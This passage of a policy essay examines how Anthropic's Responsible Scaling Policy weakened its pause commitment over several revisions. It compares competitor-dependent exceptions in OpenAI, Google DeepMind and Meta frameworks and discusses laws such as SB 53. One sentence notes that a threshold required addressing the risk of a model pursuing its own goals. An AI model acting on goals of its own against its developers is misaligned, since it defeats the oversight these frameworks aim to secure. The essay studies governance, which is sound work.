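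Anthropic says it mostly kept to this policy in its first year. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that none of these had made its models much less safe. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

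**The second version widened the exception.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But under a new footnote, which reversed the old one, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add only a little to the world's risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

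The main text still required Anthropic to pause training if a model became at least as capable as one that needed stronger security, and to resume only once that security was in place. But from October 2024 the whole commitment depended on what competitors did, and anyone who read only the summary would have missed the change.

Anthropic removed its general promise to pause in February 2026, 16 months after adding that footnote. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

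The commitments in the first group are fairly modest. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people who want to make chemical or biological weapons, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and maintain a public but non-binding list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights, are now recommendations for the industry.

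An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still have to delay a model, depending on what its competitors do. It covers only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate the work of a top research team or greatly speed up AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
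- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

It also promises a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Neither of the two delay commitments covers a close race against a careless rival, which is where a cautious company would be most afraid of losing market share. The second is also hard to trigger because it depends on every competitor. Suppose each of n competitors has an 80% chance of being careful enough, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are is

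0.8^n

which is 64% for two competitors and 33% for five. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, which it had always been free to do. Later that month it gave more power to the trust that can choose most of its directors. The trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval.

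The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refined the definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research appears to have doubled the overall pace of progress. AI that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere doesn't count, for example if it keeps progress at its old speed when it would otherwise have fallen by half.

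METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, which would put the company near the threshold in this definition. Crossing it would bring the appendix into force and require an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed.

### Would pausing alone make anyone safer?

Anthropic defended dropping the pause commitment on safety grounds. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then, it argued, end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

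Whether that is right depends partly on how many customers a pause would drive away. Suppose a careful company and a careless one each have half the market, and the chance of a disaster depends on how much people use each company's models. If everyone used the careful company's newest model, the risk would be 1% a year; if everyone used the careless company's, it would be 3%. The total risk is therefore 2%. Now the careful company pauses and keeps selling its older model, which carries a risk of only 0.5%. If a fraction x of its customers leave for the careless company, the total risk becomes

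1.75% + 1.25% × x

The pause lowers the risk if fewer than one in five customers leave and raises it if more do, up to 3% if they all leave. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the careful company's safety research and the chance that its rival slows down too. But they show that Anthropic's argument depends on a loss of customers that nobody has measured.

Critics reply that Anthropic has damaged its credibility. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many people had understood the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Some of those people now doubt its newer promises too. A pause would also have been a dramatic warning that could have pushed governments to act, which a published risk report is unlikely to do. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute argue that the industry's retreat from its pause pledges has "undermined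 safety frameworks across the board".

Williams and Freund, who published their analysis through the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would break. They also agree with Anthropic that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. They welcome the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

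Their remaining objections are persuasive. Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. If it thinks no company can solve the problem alone, it should be campaigning harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that hold whatever its rivals do, such as a minimum level of spending or staffing for its safety goals. The argument against pausing while rivals continue doesn't apply to such promises, because they would cost something but not stop the company from competing.

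### What other companies allow themselves

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind had already stated in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, the company considers whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. Meta could conclude that its model would not if a rival's model already gave attackers the same help.

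| Policy | When competitors' conduct can weaken the safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an extreme emergency | Consult governments and explain the decision publicly if possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other companies don't adopt similar measures | None set out in the clause |
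| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Stronger safeguards are binding only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are careful | The board and the trust must approve a risk report that leans heavily on comparisons with rivals |

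OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the recent ones, at least on paper. OpenAI must stay more protective than the careless rival, but that minimum could be low. If most companies' safeguards scored 9 out of 10 and the careless company's scored 3, OpenAI could in principle drop to 4 if it judged that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Other companies could then compare themselves with OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry in this way.

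This could resemble the unravelling of the net-zero alliances, except that AI companies don't have to leave an alliance, because each can keep its own framework and change what it requires. Anthropic published its wider exception first, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published theirs within six months. The order doesn't prove that they copied Anthropic, since all three faced similar competition.

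Managers can also give in to commercial pressure without using any of these clauses. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the committee that advises on whether a model is safe enough to release. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.

### Fear of falling behind, or lost customers?

Anthropic did not claim that it had lost customers to less careful rivals. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while reckless competitors carried on, "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in the July version. It gave up the pause commitment because it expected that situation to arise, and it did so while growing very quickly. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026.

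The burden of complying with the old policy probably played a part too. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Once a model crossed that threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The new policy dropped both the threshold and the binding duty.

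Williams and Freund report another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. He argued that the highest level of security, which the company might eventually have needed, isn't currently possible. A company that makes a promise years in advance may be unable to keep it, however much it spends and whatever its competitors do.

The timing fits the record of corporate climate targets, where companies were more likely to keep promises that cost little. A pause commitment costs almost nothing while models are weak, and Anthropic dropped its commitment as a costly pause was getting closer. But a full rewrite of the policy must have taken longer than two weeks, so the trouble with Opus 4.6 can't have prompted it.

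Anthropic still took some safety measures after weakening its promises. In 2023 it planned to keep prompts and replies from its more dangerous models for at least 30 days, possibly in the customer's own cloud storage. It introduced its 30-day rule in 2026, after dropping its pause commitment, even though the rule put off some customers. In November it delayed training its next model, though it no longer had a general commitment to pause. Customers and critics who judged the company only by its written policy would have expected neither decision. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and outsiders have no promise to hold it to.

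There is less evidence about the other companies' motives. OpenAI's exception depends on what a rival releases, so OpenAI could lower its safeguards even while gaining customers. None of these clauses requires a company to show that caution has hurt its business.

### Pressure in the other direction

Anthropic also faced criticism for dropping the pause commitment, which was among a coalition's complaints when it declared in November 2026 that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Several safety researchers have broken with Anthropic too, which could hurt the company because it says it recruits people through its responsible practices.

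The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced models. The head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. These are conditional commitments at best, since a pause would begin only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped. The companies had not settled what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

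A chief executive who supports such a plan gives up nothing until everyone else agrees. Anthropic, however, delayed training in November without waiting for its rivals, though the delay was far shorter than the pauses that many critics want.

A joint pause could also raise an antitrust question, because customers would wait longer for better products while the companies faced less competition. The companies could reduce the legal risk by deciding separately whether to pause, as the net-zero insurers did, but then none of them could count on the others to pause. A law that imposed the same delay on everyone would largely avoid the problem.

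The laws passed so far don't go that far, but they make parts of the voluntary frameworks mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and it sets a fine of up to $1 million for each time a company violates its own framework. In the European Union, companies can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. New York's RAISE Act also builds on the companies' frameworks, according to Williams and Freund.

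Legal deadlines seem to have had some effect. As they approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks, though the Future of Life Institute still found that some lacked measurable thresholds or truly independent audits. The laws also apply to competitors that would never have adopted safety standards voluntarily, so a careful company has less reason to fear that its rivals will avoid the same work.

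But punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a document separate from its voluntary policy, so breaking the more ambitious promises in that policy may carry no fine. The fines are also tiny for companies of this size; at its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.
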